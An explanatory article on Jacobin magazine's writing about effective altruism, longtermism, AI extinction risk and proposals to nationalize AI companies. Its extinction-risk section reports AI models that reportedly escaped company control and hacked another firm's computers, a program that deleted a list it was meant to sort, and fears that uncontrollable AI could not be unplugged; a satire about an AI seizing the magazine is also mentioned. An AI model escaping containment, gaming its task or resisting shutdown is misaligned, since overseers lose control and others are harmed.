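# Jacobin magazine on AI companies, effective altruism and AI extinction risk

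## Jacobin, its writers on AI, and the terms of the dispute

Jacobin is an American socialist quarterly based in New York, with many more readers online than in print. Since 2022 its writers have argued, often with one another, about effective altruism (the charitable movement behind much of the early worry over dangerous AI), about whether AI could wipe out humanity, and about who should own the companies that build it.

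Bhaskar Sunkara founded Jacobin in 2010, when he was a 21-year-old student, with a first annual budget of $240. He told Columbia Journalism Review for its article *The ABCs of Jacobin* (2019) that he wanted "to plant a flag for a certain kind of democratic-socialist politics", which roughly means seeking common ownership of the economy through elections and unions rather than single-party rule. He modeled the magazine on William F. Buckley's conservative National Review, which had kept its distance from the Republican Party while trying to shape it. The website drew 600 visitors in its first month, so Sunkara started a print edition, reasoning that people find a physical object harder to ignore than a blog. The name comes partly from *The Black Jacobins*, a history of the Haitian Revolution by the Trinidadian Marxist C. L. R. James, whom the editors later quoted when writing about AI.

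Jacobin's print subscriptions rose from 2,000 in early 2013 to 10,000 in the summer of 2015 and 32,000 at the start of 2017. Wikipedia's *Jacobin (magazine)* links the last jump to Bernie Sanders's 2016 presidential campaign, but Donald Trump's election seems to have contributed at least as much, since 16,000 people subscribed in the two months after it. Fortune's *Bhaskar Sunkara* put the print run at 60,000 in 2020. In 2023 the magazine reported a paid print circulation of 75,000 and more than 3 million online visitors a month. Jacobin's *About* page still gave the same numbers in May 2026, probably because nobody had updated it. The business is small, with revenue of about $4.1 million in 2024, slightly less than it spent, according to InfluenceWatch's *Jacobin*, a profile by a conservative watchdog.

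Jacobin attacks tech billionaires, but it also has many critics to its left. Jason E. Smith, in The Brooklyn Rail's *Let Us Be Terrible* (April 2016), links it to the Democratic Socialists of America, an organization that has long worked through the Democratic Party. He accuses the editors of repackaging that group's proposals from the early 1980s, above all full employment, for readers born after 1989. He also criticizes the "market socialism" of Seth Ackerman, a Jacobin editor, because its socialized firms would still compete for profit and so, in his view, still behave like capitalist ones. Smith also expected a wave of automation that would reach white-collar jobs, and doubted that democratic socialists had any answer to it. That was a bit unfair, since one of the magazine's early successes, Peter Frase's "Four Futures" (2012), was about what might follow if machines did all the work.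 In 2017 Uday Jain, in the British magazine New Socialist, faulted Jacobin for putting class ahead of race and gender, and in 2022 the Trotskyist site Left Voice criticized its closeness to the Democrats.

### The vocabulary

Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find how a given amount of money or time can do the most good. The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started it. Alice Crary writes in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), a hostile history, that its members at first worked mainly on poverty in the global South and on factory farming. The stock example of an effective gift is the mosquito net. GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, estimates that handing out nets against malaria saves a life for about $5,500 on average, according to The New Atlantis' *Shouldn't charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?*.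 An effective altruist would ask whether any other gift does more good for the same money.

Some effective altruists practice "earning to give," taking the best-paid work they can get in order to donate the proceeds. Sam Bankman-Fried was the most famous of them. He founded his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, with the stated purpose of giving away 99 percent of the wealth it brought him, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (October 2022). FTX collapsed the next month, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

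Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority, because most people who will ever live may not yet be born. Garrison Lovely opens Jacobin's *The Socialist Case for Longtermism* (2022) by noting that humans have around 700,000 years left if they last as long as a typical mammalian species. Crary describes longtermists as a conspicuous subset of effective altruists, though people often treat longtermism and effective altruism as the same thing. An effective altruist can work only on present-day causes, such as distributing mosquito nets.

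The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "existential risk" in 2002, and Émile Torres's Current Affairs article *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (2021) traces longtermism back to Bostrom's work. Bostrom's term covers anything that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, including an engineered plague or a machine. "Extinction risk", or x-risk, here means only the risk that advanced AI kills humanity or permanently takes away its control over its future. Such a loss of control would count even if everyone survived. People can worry about this risk without accepting longtermism, since the first people it would harm are alive now. The AI in these scenarios is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at almost any intellectual task.

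"Doomer" is an informal and often hostile name for someone who thinks AI is likely to cause human extinction, and "doomerism" is that outlook. *Populism, or, The Cultural Logic of Late Fascism*, a 2026 e-flux essay, pairs the doomer with the "boomer", who expects the same technology to bring abundance. Effective accelerationism, whose supporters want AI built as fast as possible, belongs on the boomer side. Its name is a play on effective altruism (EA), and The New Atlantis presents the movement as a backlash against EA.

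The AI ethics camp consists of researchers and campaigners who focus first on AI's present harms, such as discrimination and surveillance. They are often impatient with talk of extinction, but they share opponents with the people who worry about it. In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen lists both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the ideas he regards as hostile to progress.

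Jacobin's writers also use older socialist terms. Capital is wealth invested for profit and, by extension, the class of people who own it, so a Jacobin writer who describes what capital wants is describing what those people want. Surplus value is Karl Marx's term for the value workers produce beyond their wages. If a clerk adds $300 of value in a day and earns $180, the other $120 is surplus value. For Marx, all profit comes from surplus value. An employer can increase it by lengthening the working day, installing machinery that raises output per hour, or reorganizing the job so that a lower-paid worker can do it.

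That last method often involves deskilling, which means breaking skilled work into simpler tasks that lower-paid workers who are easier to replace can do. The American Marxist Harry Braverman made the idea famous in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). *Technology and Socialist Strategy* (2015) discussed both Marx's and Braverman's views on machinery in Jacobin more than seven years before ChatGPT was released.

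The systemic change objection is the charge that EA neglects the political and economic institutions that cause the suffering it tries to relieve. Nationalization means taking a company wholly or partly into public ownership. The plan that Jacobin's writers argued over in 2026 was for half public ownership.

### Who wrote what

Lovely published his essay on longtermism on 13 September 2022, two months before FTX collapsed. The next two articles on EA came after the collapse and are much less friendly. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is No Substitute for a Better Society*, from December 2022, begins with a debate about taxation between its author and the libertarian philosopher Michael Huemer. The author is probably Ben Burgis, a Jacobin columnist and philosophy teacher. His publisher's page, Collective Ink's *Ben Burgis*, mentions his debates with libertarians. The sociologist Linsey McGoey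 wrote the second article, Jacobin's *Elite Universities Gave Us Effective Altruism, the Dumbest Idea of the Century*, which Bunk's *Linsey McGoey* page dates to 19 January 2023. It has the magazine's rudest headline on the subject and is the only article on her Jacobin author page.

Lovely is the writer who keeps returning to the subject. He is a freelance writer in Brooklyn with a podcast, *The Most Interesting People I Know*, and has also written about prisons and interviewed rock singers for Jacobin. His Jacobin page lists the longtermism essay, a cover story on extinction risk, an article on Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of SB 1047 (a California AI safety bill) and, most recently, "The Bosses' Oldest Dream", on computers and labor discipline.

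The cover story was for issue 52 of Jacobin, *Artificial Intelligence* (winter 2024), which is the closest thing the magazine has to a collective statement on AI, though it falls well short of one. The editors opened the issue with a passage from *Facing Reality* (1958), by C. L. R. James and Grace C. Lee. "No worker is against automation as such", James and Lee write, since it could free everyone from want, but it also forces workers to ask how they are to live. The passage is compatible with nearly every position that Jacobin's writers have since taken on AI and work.

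Leif Weatherby's feature, "The Silicon-Tongued Devil", is as much about the politics of language models as their engineering. These models, the systems behind ChatGPT, learn from enormous quantities of text to produce more of it. He argues that a model trained on a culture's language produces text that reinforces the culture's basic assumptions. He wants the left to scrutinize the linguistics of Noam Chomsky, who holds that the capacity for grammar is inborn and who dismissed ChatGPT in 2023 as no guide to how people use language. Chomsky was a slightly awkward target, because his praise for Jacobin is the first endorsement on the magazine's "About" page.

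Anton Jäger, in "Automated Intimacy", writes about Replika, an app that offers its users an AI companion or lover, and argues that the present loneliness epidemic is not the first under capitalism. According to a shop listing by Colours May Vary, the 128-page issue also covers J. G. Ballard's dystopias, the birth of techno in Detroit, AI schoolteachers and cyberpunk schemes in the Saudi desert. Jacobin's *Do Not Fear the New Jacobin* (2024), a satire the magazine ran that same winter, is narrated by an AI that has seized control of the magazine. The AI regrets to report that output fell and the interiors ended up taupe every time it simulated democratic socialism, which it has done many times.

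In a letter in Jacobin's *Issue 53*, Michael Novick of Culver City, California, said the editors had missed the "digital sweatshops" where people do the work that machine learning depends on, and what he saw as the main market for AI, "war-making and repression". Going by the three features, he had a point. The magazine has since partly addressed the second omission with Ben Wray's review of a book on AI and geopolitics, *How Big Tech Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bombs*.

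Another correspondent, not a regular reader, admired the design but thought AI was hype, like driverless cars a few years earlier, and that anyone who expected it to change the world within a decade was "radically off base". That decade isn't over, but by July 2026, when Jacobin published Dustin Guastella's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), AI stocks made up roughly a third of the American stock market. Guastella thinks that may be a bubble. If it is, it is large enough that its collapse would change a good deal.

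After issue 52, the articles focus increasingly on power and ownership. Sanders and Schneier (2024) criticized the "frontier" metaphor in *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (Nathan Sanders, not the senator). Moscrop (2025), in *Democratize AI or Make the AI Oligarchy an Inevitability*, warned against leaving the technology to its present owners. Alexander Brentler, an editor of the German edition, wrote the more deflationary "Artificial Intelligence Solves Problems We Don't Have", listed on his Jacobin author page.

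In the summer of 2026, Bernie Sanders proposed moving half the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund, and Jacobin ran at least half a dozen responses. Guastella supported the plan. So did *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026), almost certainly by Burgis, since a later article names him and Guastella as the plan's two supporters. That article, *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026), partly agrees with Cecilia Rikap, who had objected to a purely American scheme. *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) replies directly to Guastella. *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026), published in August, proposes a different form of ownership.

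| Date | Author | Title | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September 2022 | Garrison Lovely | *The Socialist Case for Longtermism* | Longtermism and socialism |
| December 2022 | Probably Ben Burgis | *Effective Altruism Is No Substitute for a Better Society* | EA as a strategy |
| 19 January 2023 | Linsey McGoey | *Elite Universities Gave Us Effective Altruism, the Dumbest Idea of the Century* | EA, universities and billionaires |
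| Winter 2024 | Leif Weatherby | *The Silicon-Tongued Devil* | Language models |
| Winter 2024 | Anton Jäger | *Automated Intimacy* | AI companions |
| Winter 2024 | Garrison Lovely | *Can Humanity Survive AI?* | Extinction risk |
| 28 February 2024 | Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier | *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* | The frontier metaphor |
| June 2025 | David Moscrop | *Democratize AI or Make the AI Oligarchy an Inevitability* | Control of AI |
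| July 2026 | Dustin Guastella | *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* | Public ownership |
| July 2026 | Probably Ben Burgis | *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* | Public ownership |
| July 2026 | Unconfirmed | *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* | Reply to Guastella |
| July 2026 | Unconfirmed | *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* | Who makes decisions about AI |
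| August 2026 | Unconfirmed | *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* | Purpose trusts |

These articles express individual writers' views, and several directly contradict each other. Sunkara has said that all his writers "fit within a broad socialist tradition", but they have little else in common here. Jacobin published a socialist defense of longtermism and, four months later, an article calling the movement that popularized it the dumbest idea of the century. So "Jacobin's view" of AI can only mean a range of arguments, and it matters which writer made each one.

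## Jacobin on effective altruism and longtermism

Garrison Lovely's September 2022 Jacobin essay starts from the premise that people not yet born matter, which he thinks socialists already accept when they talk about climate change. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which someone breaks a bottle in the woods and, a hundred years later, the glass cuts a young girl. She did not exist when the bottle broke, but that hardly excuses the person who broke it. Lovely concludes that we should no more discount people for living later than for living on the other side of the world, and he calls this "socialist common sense". He adds that socialists object to the power of a few over the many, and that the living have power over a much larger number of future people, who cannot answer back.

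The bottle example proves less than he suggests. It shows that injuring a future person is wrong, but not that the far future should be a priority. Longtermists usually argue for that with arithmetic, and Émile Torres gives an example in Current Affairs. If 100 trillion people are still to come, as MacAskill and his fellow philosopher Hilary Greaves suppose, then cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or one chance in a hundred million, is worth a million lives on average. A socialist can agree that we shouldn't leave broken glass for future people and still reject that calculation, for instance on the grounds that failing to bring someone into existence wrongs nobody. Nathan J. Robinson makes a similar argument in Current Affairs' *Defective Altruism* (2022). He writes that socialists of course care about the future, since they are trying to build a better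 world for the people who will live in it. He thinks longtermists add only the odd parts, such as a moral case for settling space.

Longtermists have complained about how their critics quote them. Torres quotes Bostrom as saying that reducing existential risk should be priorities one to four. *Response to recent criticisms of longtermism* points out that Torres leaves out the start of the sentence, where Bostrom limits the claim to standard utilitarians (people who judge acts by the total well-being they produce). A reply to Robinson, *[Crosspost] Article on polarisation against longtermism*, adds that nobody has to be a utilitarian to care about future generations. Both corrections are fair, but they also bring longtermism closer to the mild, much less demanding version that Lovely defended.

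Lovely's argument shows at most that a socialist may be a longtermist. There is also an academic argument that a longtermist should be at least somewhat anticapitalist. The argument is that future people cannot buy anything today, so market prices do not reflect harm to them. If Alphabet, Google's parent company, owned a technology that made human extinction less likely, everyone would benefit whether or not they paid, so few would pay, and the unborn could not. Alphabet would use the technology only if its own shareholders gained more than it cost them. By the same reasoning, it could profit from a slightly useful product that made extinction more likely.

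The other part of the argument is about interest. US government debt has paid about 1.7 percent a year after inflation over the past 30 years. An investor who can earn that much will prefer $20 today to $100 in a century, or even $400 million in a thousand years. Longtermists think future people count as much as present ones, so they should worry that people who calculate this way make most of the world's large investments.

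This is a better argument for restraining markets than for replacing them. Unborn people cannot vote either, and an elected planning board would face constant pressure to spend on current voters.

### The collapse of FTX

MacAskill met Sam Bankman-Fried, then an undergraduate at MIT, in 2012 and advised him to earn to give, according to Alice Crary in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*. Bankman-Fried started a trading firm, Alameda Research, which profited from differences in the price of bitcoin between countries. Friends in EA helped him find contacts in Japan and money to trade with. *What the collapse of FTX means* quotes one of his senior engineers as saying that Alameda "couldn't have taken off without EA". His next company was FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. It brought him a fortune of about $16 billion and made him by far the richest person in the movement, according to Georgetown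 University's *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?*.

Sam Bankman-Fried was secretly using FTX customers' money to cover his own trades. When customers rushed to withdraw their deposits in early November 2022, the company could not pay them, and a last-minute sale fell through. FTX had filed for bankruptcy by 11 November. Revolving Door Project's *Money From Nothing* calls the loss of his fortune the largest overnight destruction of personal wealth in modern history. He was convicted of fraud and money laundering a year later, as McBain reports in *Sam Bankman-Fried and the effective altruism delusion* (2023). In March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

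The collapse hit EA's own institutions. The FTX Future Fund had committed more than $160 million in 2022, and its staff resigned on 10 November, warning that it would probably be unable to honor many of its grants. Crary lists $14 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, MacAskill's main organization, and $15 million for Longview Philanthropy. MacAskill advised both Longview and the Future Fund. The New Republic's *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Moral Emptiness of Effective Altruism* quotes a statement in which MacAskill said that if FTX's executives had defrauded customers, they had not acted on effective altruist principles.

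Jacobin ran Linsey McGoey's attack on EA two months later. The summary under the headline says the support of "billionaires like Sam Bankman-Fried" helped produce the movement. This has the order wrong, because the movement existed before he had any money, and one of its founders encouraged him to make some. The more damaging lesson of FTX is that a movement that urges people to get rich in finance, and then depends on those who do, has a strong reason not to ask how they did it, though the fraud has no bearing on whether mosquito nets save lives.

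The hostile articles in Jacobin and elsewhere tend to combine several accusations that require different kinds of evidence. To show that EA's method ignores institutions, critics would need evidence that its evaluators pass over political work that would do more good than the charities they recommend. Showing that EA's funding gives the rich influence would require tracing money to people and those people to decisions, and establishing that the decisions would otherwise have been different. The accusation that EA's ideas excuse inequality requires texts in which effective altruists argue for inequality, or evidence that people who accept their ideas grow more tolerant of it. FTX is poor evidence for any of these three accusations, though it is decent evidence that EA depended on a rich man.

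### The systemic change objection

"Effective Altruism Is No Substitute for a Better Society", a Jacobin article probably by Burgis, objects to EA's method. Its summary calls EA "catnip to well-meaning and intellectually inclined donors" but says it falls short as a strategy for tackling what is wrong with the world. This is the systemic change objection, which the magazine had made before. In Jacobin's *Against Charity* (2015), Mathew Snow begins with the drowning child whom the philosopher Peter Singer uses to argue that we must help distant strangers. Snow agrees that a passerby should rescue the child, but he would rather challenge capitalism's "institutionalized taking" than build a culture of giving. He argues that while charities publicize hunger, investors buy up fertile land in poor countries and grow crops for customers who can pay more.

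The effective altruist blogger jefftk (2015), in *Anti-Capitalist Effective Altruism*, thanked Snow for taking the arguments seriously, but could not tell what he wanted socialists to do with their time or money instead. Robinson's answer is to tax the rich. He notes that Singer's seven-point plan for ending poverty has one political step, asking your representatives to direct foreign aid to the poorest people. A tax on Wall Street would surely move far more money than a few generous bankers could, but Robinson's readers can only campaign for one, so they have to consider how likely the campaign is to win.

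Suppose a donor has $1 million and a charity can save a life for $5,000, so the gift would save 200 people. Suppose also that the same money could go to a campaign for a reform that would save 50,000 people, and would raise the reform's chance of passing by one percentage point. One percent of 50,000 is 500, so giving to the campaign would save 500 people on average, two and a half times as many as giving to the charity. An effective altruist who believed these numbers would have to fund the campaign, even though the money would make no difference 99 times out of 100.

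So nothing in EA's basic method rules out politics, and effective altruists have said so for years. The philosopher Brian Berkey argues that critics who say politics does more good than charity are themselves using EA's standard. Robinson mostly accepts this. He agrees that a socialist could be an effective altruist, and in his subtitle he calls socialism "the most effective altruism". He objects to the existing movement, whose leading authors wrote guides to doing good that leave out union campaigns such as Fight for 15. He also writes in Current Affairs that when he took a careers quiz from 80,000 Hours, an EA advice group, the recommended career was management consulting.

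Freiman (2025) gives the most thorough recent defense in *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?*. He imagines hundreds of children drowning in a lake while the town organizes volunteers to build a fence around it. One more volunteer will make no difference to the fence, because there are either plenty of builders already or too few to finish it. The same volunteer could save several children as a lifeguard, and Freiman thinks it would be wrong to do anything else. He argues that a potential revolutionary should likewise save people instead, because either hardly anyone else is joining the revolution or enough people are joining already.

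Freiman assumes the point in dispute by stipulating that the extra builder changes nothing, whereas the donor in the invented example buys a small chance of changing a great deal. He allows that political work is sometimes the best thing an individual can do, and says that EA then recommends it. The legal philosopher Brian Leiter objects that if everyone reasons about their own small contribution, the economic system will never change. Freiman replies that we would starve if everyone became a neurosurgeon, and that this is no reason not to become one. But when farmers are scarce, food prices rise and farming pays better, and nothing comparable happens when organizers are scarce.

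Freiman is more convincing when he argues against the idea that only root causes matter. He cites the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen, who thought it would be grotesque to refuse a poor person money on the grounds that the real problem was the system. But Freiman defends EA only as an account of our duty to benefit people, and sets aside duties of justice, which many socialists care about most.

A socialist can object to the hypothetical calculation even though it favors politics. The campaign saves more people than the charity only if the gift raises the chance of reform by more than 0.4 percentage points. At 0.3 points, it saves 150 people on average, fewer than the charity does. Nobody can tell a 0.3-point increase from one just above 0.4 before a political fight, or even after it, because each reform passes or fails only once. An evaluator who admits this will tend to prefer nets, because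 researchers can test them in trials. The alternative is to guess the increase, in which case the result depends on the guess.

Many socialists would also object to the donor being the one who makes this calculation. The donor chose the reform, the measure of success and the people to help. If the gift works, a rich person has changed the law for everyone else, which is the kind of power socialists want to abolish. Lovely sympathizes with both sides. On Clearer Thinking's *What do socialism and effective altruism have in common?* (2024), he described effective altruism and the left as the only movements that take equal concern for people everywhere seriously. He thinks socialism better explains why some people have billions while others die for want of $5,000, a question effective altruists seldom ask.

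Crary would reject the calculation altogether. Her *Against ‘Effective Altruism’*, in Radical Philosophy, starts with the 2019 ratings from Animal Charity Evaluators, an EA-aligned group, which gave nine organizations its top two ratings. At least eight worked on farmed animals. Six of those mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming, and two aimed at structural change. The group said it had more confidence in its estimates of short-term effects than in its estimates of the effects of changing the system. Crary calls this measurability bias and says it disadvantages organizations such as vegan groups in Black and Brown neighborhoods that work through churches and local markets. The sample is small and comes from one part of EA, but it does show the bias.

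The usual reply is that better measurement can correct this, but Crary disagrees. Effective altruists try to add up well-being as an impartial observer of the universe might. She argues that nobody can recognize an injustice from that standpoint, because seeing what is wrong with a slaughterhouse, or what a protest movement has achieved, takes a sense of the history and some sympathy with the people involved. So she considers "the most good" a confused idea that more data cannot fix. In a public debate three years later, *Debate about Effective Altruism*, Crary (2024) said that people should abandon the whole project.

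Crary and Robinson, who are often cited as allies, therefore disagree on a basic point. Robinson thinks socialism produces better results, while Crary doubts that anyone can rank results that way. Her view avoids the problem of the unknowable odds but creates another, because activists also have to choose between a strike fund and a leaflet, and they need some basis for expecting more from one than the other. She would say that experience and judgment can guide that choice without a common unit. Perhaps they can, but that is little help to donors with less experience than an organizer. Crooked Timber's *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism* (2024) credits the philosopher Richard Pettigrew with a milder view, in which EA is an imperfect tool that works better when its users pay attention to local knowledge. Much of Crary's evidence fits this view as well as it fits her own.

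### Inequality and the Bostrom email

McGoey criticizes EA's ideas and the universities that produced them. She opens her Jacobin article with the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford center that Bostrom founded, and an email he sent to a mailing list in 1996. In it, Bostrom wrote that Black people are less intelligent than white people, said that he liked the sentence and thought it true, and used a racial slur to describe how others would hear it. The email resurfaced in January 2023, and Bostrom published an apology that month. He called the email disgusting, repudiated it, and said he had apologized within a day of sending it. Many readers found the apology inadequate because he declined to say whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups, which he said was outside his expertise. Oxford closed the institute in April 2024.

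The email is ugly and reveals something about Bostrom at the time, but it is weak evidence that effective altruism is a defense of inequality. He wrote it more than a decade before the movement began, and no effective altruist argument depends on it.

Torres found some better evidence. In a 2013 doctoral thesis, the longtermist Nick Beckstead argued that saving a life in a rich country may be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because people in rich countries innovate and produce more. Toby Ord, one of EA's founders, has praised the thesis as one of the best texts on existential risk. Here the unequal conclusion does follow from longtermist reasoning, because what counts is each life's effect on the distant future. Crary gives a different kind of example, quoting Singer's description of Bill Gates and Warren Buffett as "the greatest effective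 altruists in human history". The praise is odd for a philosophy of equal concern, unless it doesn't matter how a fortune was made.

But EA became known for sending rich people's money to some of the poorest people in the world, and Singer himself has argued against putting the far future first. The charge of excusing inequality fits Beckstead's passage well, but it is a poor description of donating mosquito nets. To support the charge against the movement, McGoey would need to show that effective altruists acted on ideas like Beckstead's, for example by moving money from poor countries to rich ones for his reasons.

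### Chip controls and China

Jacobin's most specific accusation is that longtermists were "key players" in the Biden administration's October 2022 decision to severely restrict sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Jacob Davis makes this argument in *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) by tracing several careers. Jason Matheny, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, sat on a national commission on AI that urged the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in microelectronics. In September 2020 he asked Congress for export controls on chipmaking equipment, and in 2021 and 2022 he held senior technology posts in the White House. Before joining the National Security Council, Saif Khan argued for controls at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown think tank funded by the EA-aligned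 foundation Open Philanthropy.

Effective altruists took the article seriously. In a forum discussion, *[Linkpost] Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*, one critic accepted that CSET had contributed a good deal to the controls and that worse relations with China were a real concern. But the critic rejected Davis's claim that the controls had wrecked supply chains, and doubted that Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who chaired the commission, was a longtermist. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, drawing on reporting by WIRED, also traces the key work on the controls to Matheny and other officials with ties to CSET.

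The network was real and its members held relevant jobs, but it is harder to say whether they changed the outcome. The government's stated reasons for the controls included Chinese nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and surveillance, which worried many officials who had never heard of longtermism. The first Trump administration had already restricted the Chinese company Huawei's access to American chip technology. In 2023, Davis concluded fairly cautiously that the policy at least had longtermists' enthusiastic approval, even if it was not their direct product. In Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (February 2024), he wrote that the controls gave "every indication of being carefully directed" by CSET. The careers he had traced do not establish this much stronger claim.

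Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) relays a Politico report that Open Philanthropy gave the RAND Corporation $5.5 million for research on AI risk and $10 million for work on biosecurity, to spend at the discretion of Matheny, by then RAND's chief executive. Those grants are good evidence of how EA money reaches Washington, but RAND received them in April and May 2023, so they cannot explain a decision made in October 2022.

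### Money and influence in 2026

It is hard to say how much money effective altruists now control. The $46 billion in commitments that Robinson cited in September 2022 came mostly from a few billionaires and probably included much of Bankman-Fried's fortune, since FTX had not yet collapsed. Crary's figure of more than $400 million a year moving through EA-affiliated groups is a better guide to actual giving, though it dates from 2023. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, outlasted FTX because its money came mainly from Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

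EA's influence in Washington looks less secure than it did to Davis. In 2025 the second Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia resume selling China its H20 chip, designed to comply with the earlier export rules. According to Phenomenal World (2025), this took personal lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who told the president that America was better off with China dependent on American chips. A chip company's head talking to the president is a more familiar way for the rich to influence AI policy than a foundation's grants to a think tank, and here it worked better.

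Davis accused effective altruists of starting a cold war with China, but they now also have critics on the right who accuse them of the opposite. In *‘Effective Altruists’ Want China To Win The AI Race*, the conservative commentator James Erwin compares them to hippies who wanted to disarm in the face of the Soviet Union. He cites as evidence their belief that helping all of humanity matters more than helping one's neighbors.

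## Jacobin on the risk that AI destroys humanity

In *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, the cover story of Jacobin's winter 2024 issue, Garrison Lovely takes extinction risk seriously and argues that capitalism makes it worse. He says socialists who wrote about AI usually warned about discrimination or lost jobs and had been "conspicuously quiet" about the possibility that AI could kill everyone.

Lovely spent five months on the story and drew on interviews and written exchanges with three dozen people, according to his *My Cover Story in Jacobin* (2024). Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on the neural networks behind modern AI, told him that building systems able to overpower us should be a crime. Richard Sutton, another leading AI scientist, said that human understanding could carry on without "meat humans". Lovely also interviewed AI ethics researchers and several skeptics,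 and gives them a fair amount of space.

He discloses his own ties to effective altruism. He discovered the movement in 2017 and began giving 10 to 20 percent of his income to global health and farm animal charities. He also volunteered as a local organizer and later received a grant from EA Funds for work on New York politics. EA Funds gets money from Open Philanthropy, which also funds many of the AI safety groups in the story. These ties may have affected whom he called, but they don't seem to have made him a believer in AI risk from the start. He says he was wary of the movement's AI people when there was already so much avoidable suffering.

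### From profit to extinction

Lovely begins with competition between AI companies. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google declared a "code red" and rushed out its own chatbot, Bard, over the objections of employees who called it "a pathological liar". Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, doubts that good intentions matter much under such pressure.

OpenAI's structure was meant to resist the pressure. Its nonprofit board owed a duty to humanity rather than to investors, and in November 2023 the board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, offered jobs to all of OpenAI's employees, and most threatened to accept. Altman was back within a week. Lovely notes that the board seems to have fired Altman because it distrusted him, not because a particular product alarmed it, so investors weren't overruling a safety decision. But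 the board still could not remove a chief executive whom the investors and staff wanted to keep.

Companies that cut corners on safety also expose people to risks they never agreed to. Suppose skipping some safety tests would earn a company $10 billion but carry a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that costs the world $100 trillion. The average cost to the world is $100 billion, ten times the company's gain. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth. If it is worth $500 billion, its own average loss is only $500 million, so it has a financial incentive to skip the tests.

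The goal of this race is AGI, which Lovely describes as the worker capitalists dream of, one that never tires or needs bathroom breaks. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, told him that a maximally efficient market economy would have no people in it, because humans are "just very inefficient creatures for making money".

The abilities that would make AGI profitable would also make it dangerous. If an AI can do a scientist's job for a few dollars a day, its owner can run millions of copies and have some of them design better AI. Lovely reports the fear that the resulting systems would harm people without malice, as dam builders might flood an anthill. He answers the common objection that we could just unplug them by saying that a system powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably be the most valuable thing in existence, and that it might be easier to unplug the New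 York Stock Exchange.

This step needs more support than the others, because an obedient AGI could make its owner rich without threatening the species. Lovely therefore also has to show that developers cannot reliably give a powerful system the goals they want. He cites an October 2023 paper by Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, who say that nobody knows how to do this when the goals involve complex values. He also gives odd examples, including a program that was supposed to remove sorting errors from a list and instead deleted the list. Effective altruists who read the story objected that current chatbots mostly do what their users ask, and that no company has a commercial reason to build a ruthless machine.

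That objection was stronger in 2024 than it is now. In August 2026, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office released a letter to AI companies about an OpenAI model that had escaped the company's control and hacked into another company's computers. Anthropic and Meta then found that their own models had escaped in similar ways. The companies had strong reasons to keep these models contained and failed to do so, though this doesn't prove that AI systems will be ruthless.

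Lovely ends by comparing AI with the corporations that make it. AI safety researchers worry about a "misaligned optimizer", meaning something that very effectively pursues a target that leaves out most of what people care about. A company that maximizes profit while poisoning a river fits the description fairly well. So he thinks the dispute between people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms hides a more important conflict between trillion-dollar companies and civil society groups, which he sums up as "capitalism versus humanity".

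His own reporting is more complicated than the slogan. A developer at a leading lab told him that the people in charge mostly want profit as a way to raise money, because they expect AI to make money unnecessary. The developer said the pressure for returns comes from their investors. Sutton wants superintelligence because he thinks it would be the greatest intellectual achievement ever. Capitalism gives such people enormous resources, but some would want to build superintelligence even without it.

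### Is extinction talk advertising?

Many on the left suspect that AI companies like talk of extinction because it makes their products seem impressive. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, told Lovely that talk of existential risk is "a play to take all the air out of the room" and prevent action on present problems. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, an AI ethics researcher, made the milder claim that if the tech giants have to be the villain, they would rather the harm be abstract and far off.

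Lovely finds Raji's version much more plausible. He argues against the stronger version by citing the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that called reducing extinction risk from AI a global priority. Nearly 700 people signed it, most of them academics. Only one ran a publicly traded company: Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of Open Philanthropy, who ran the productivity software company Asana. No Meta executive signed, and neither did anyone from Amazon, Apple or IBM. Lovely asks why the heads of Big Tech didn't sign if they wanted to spread the idea.

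Lovely's count is a weak test because it excludes the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who all signed and had perhaps the most to gain from making AI sound powerful. None of them ran a publicly traded company, since OpenAI and Anthropic were private and DeepMind belonged to Google. The count does show that the largest tech companies were not running a coordinated campaign.

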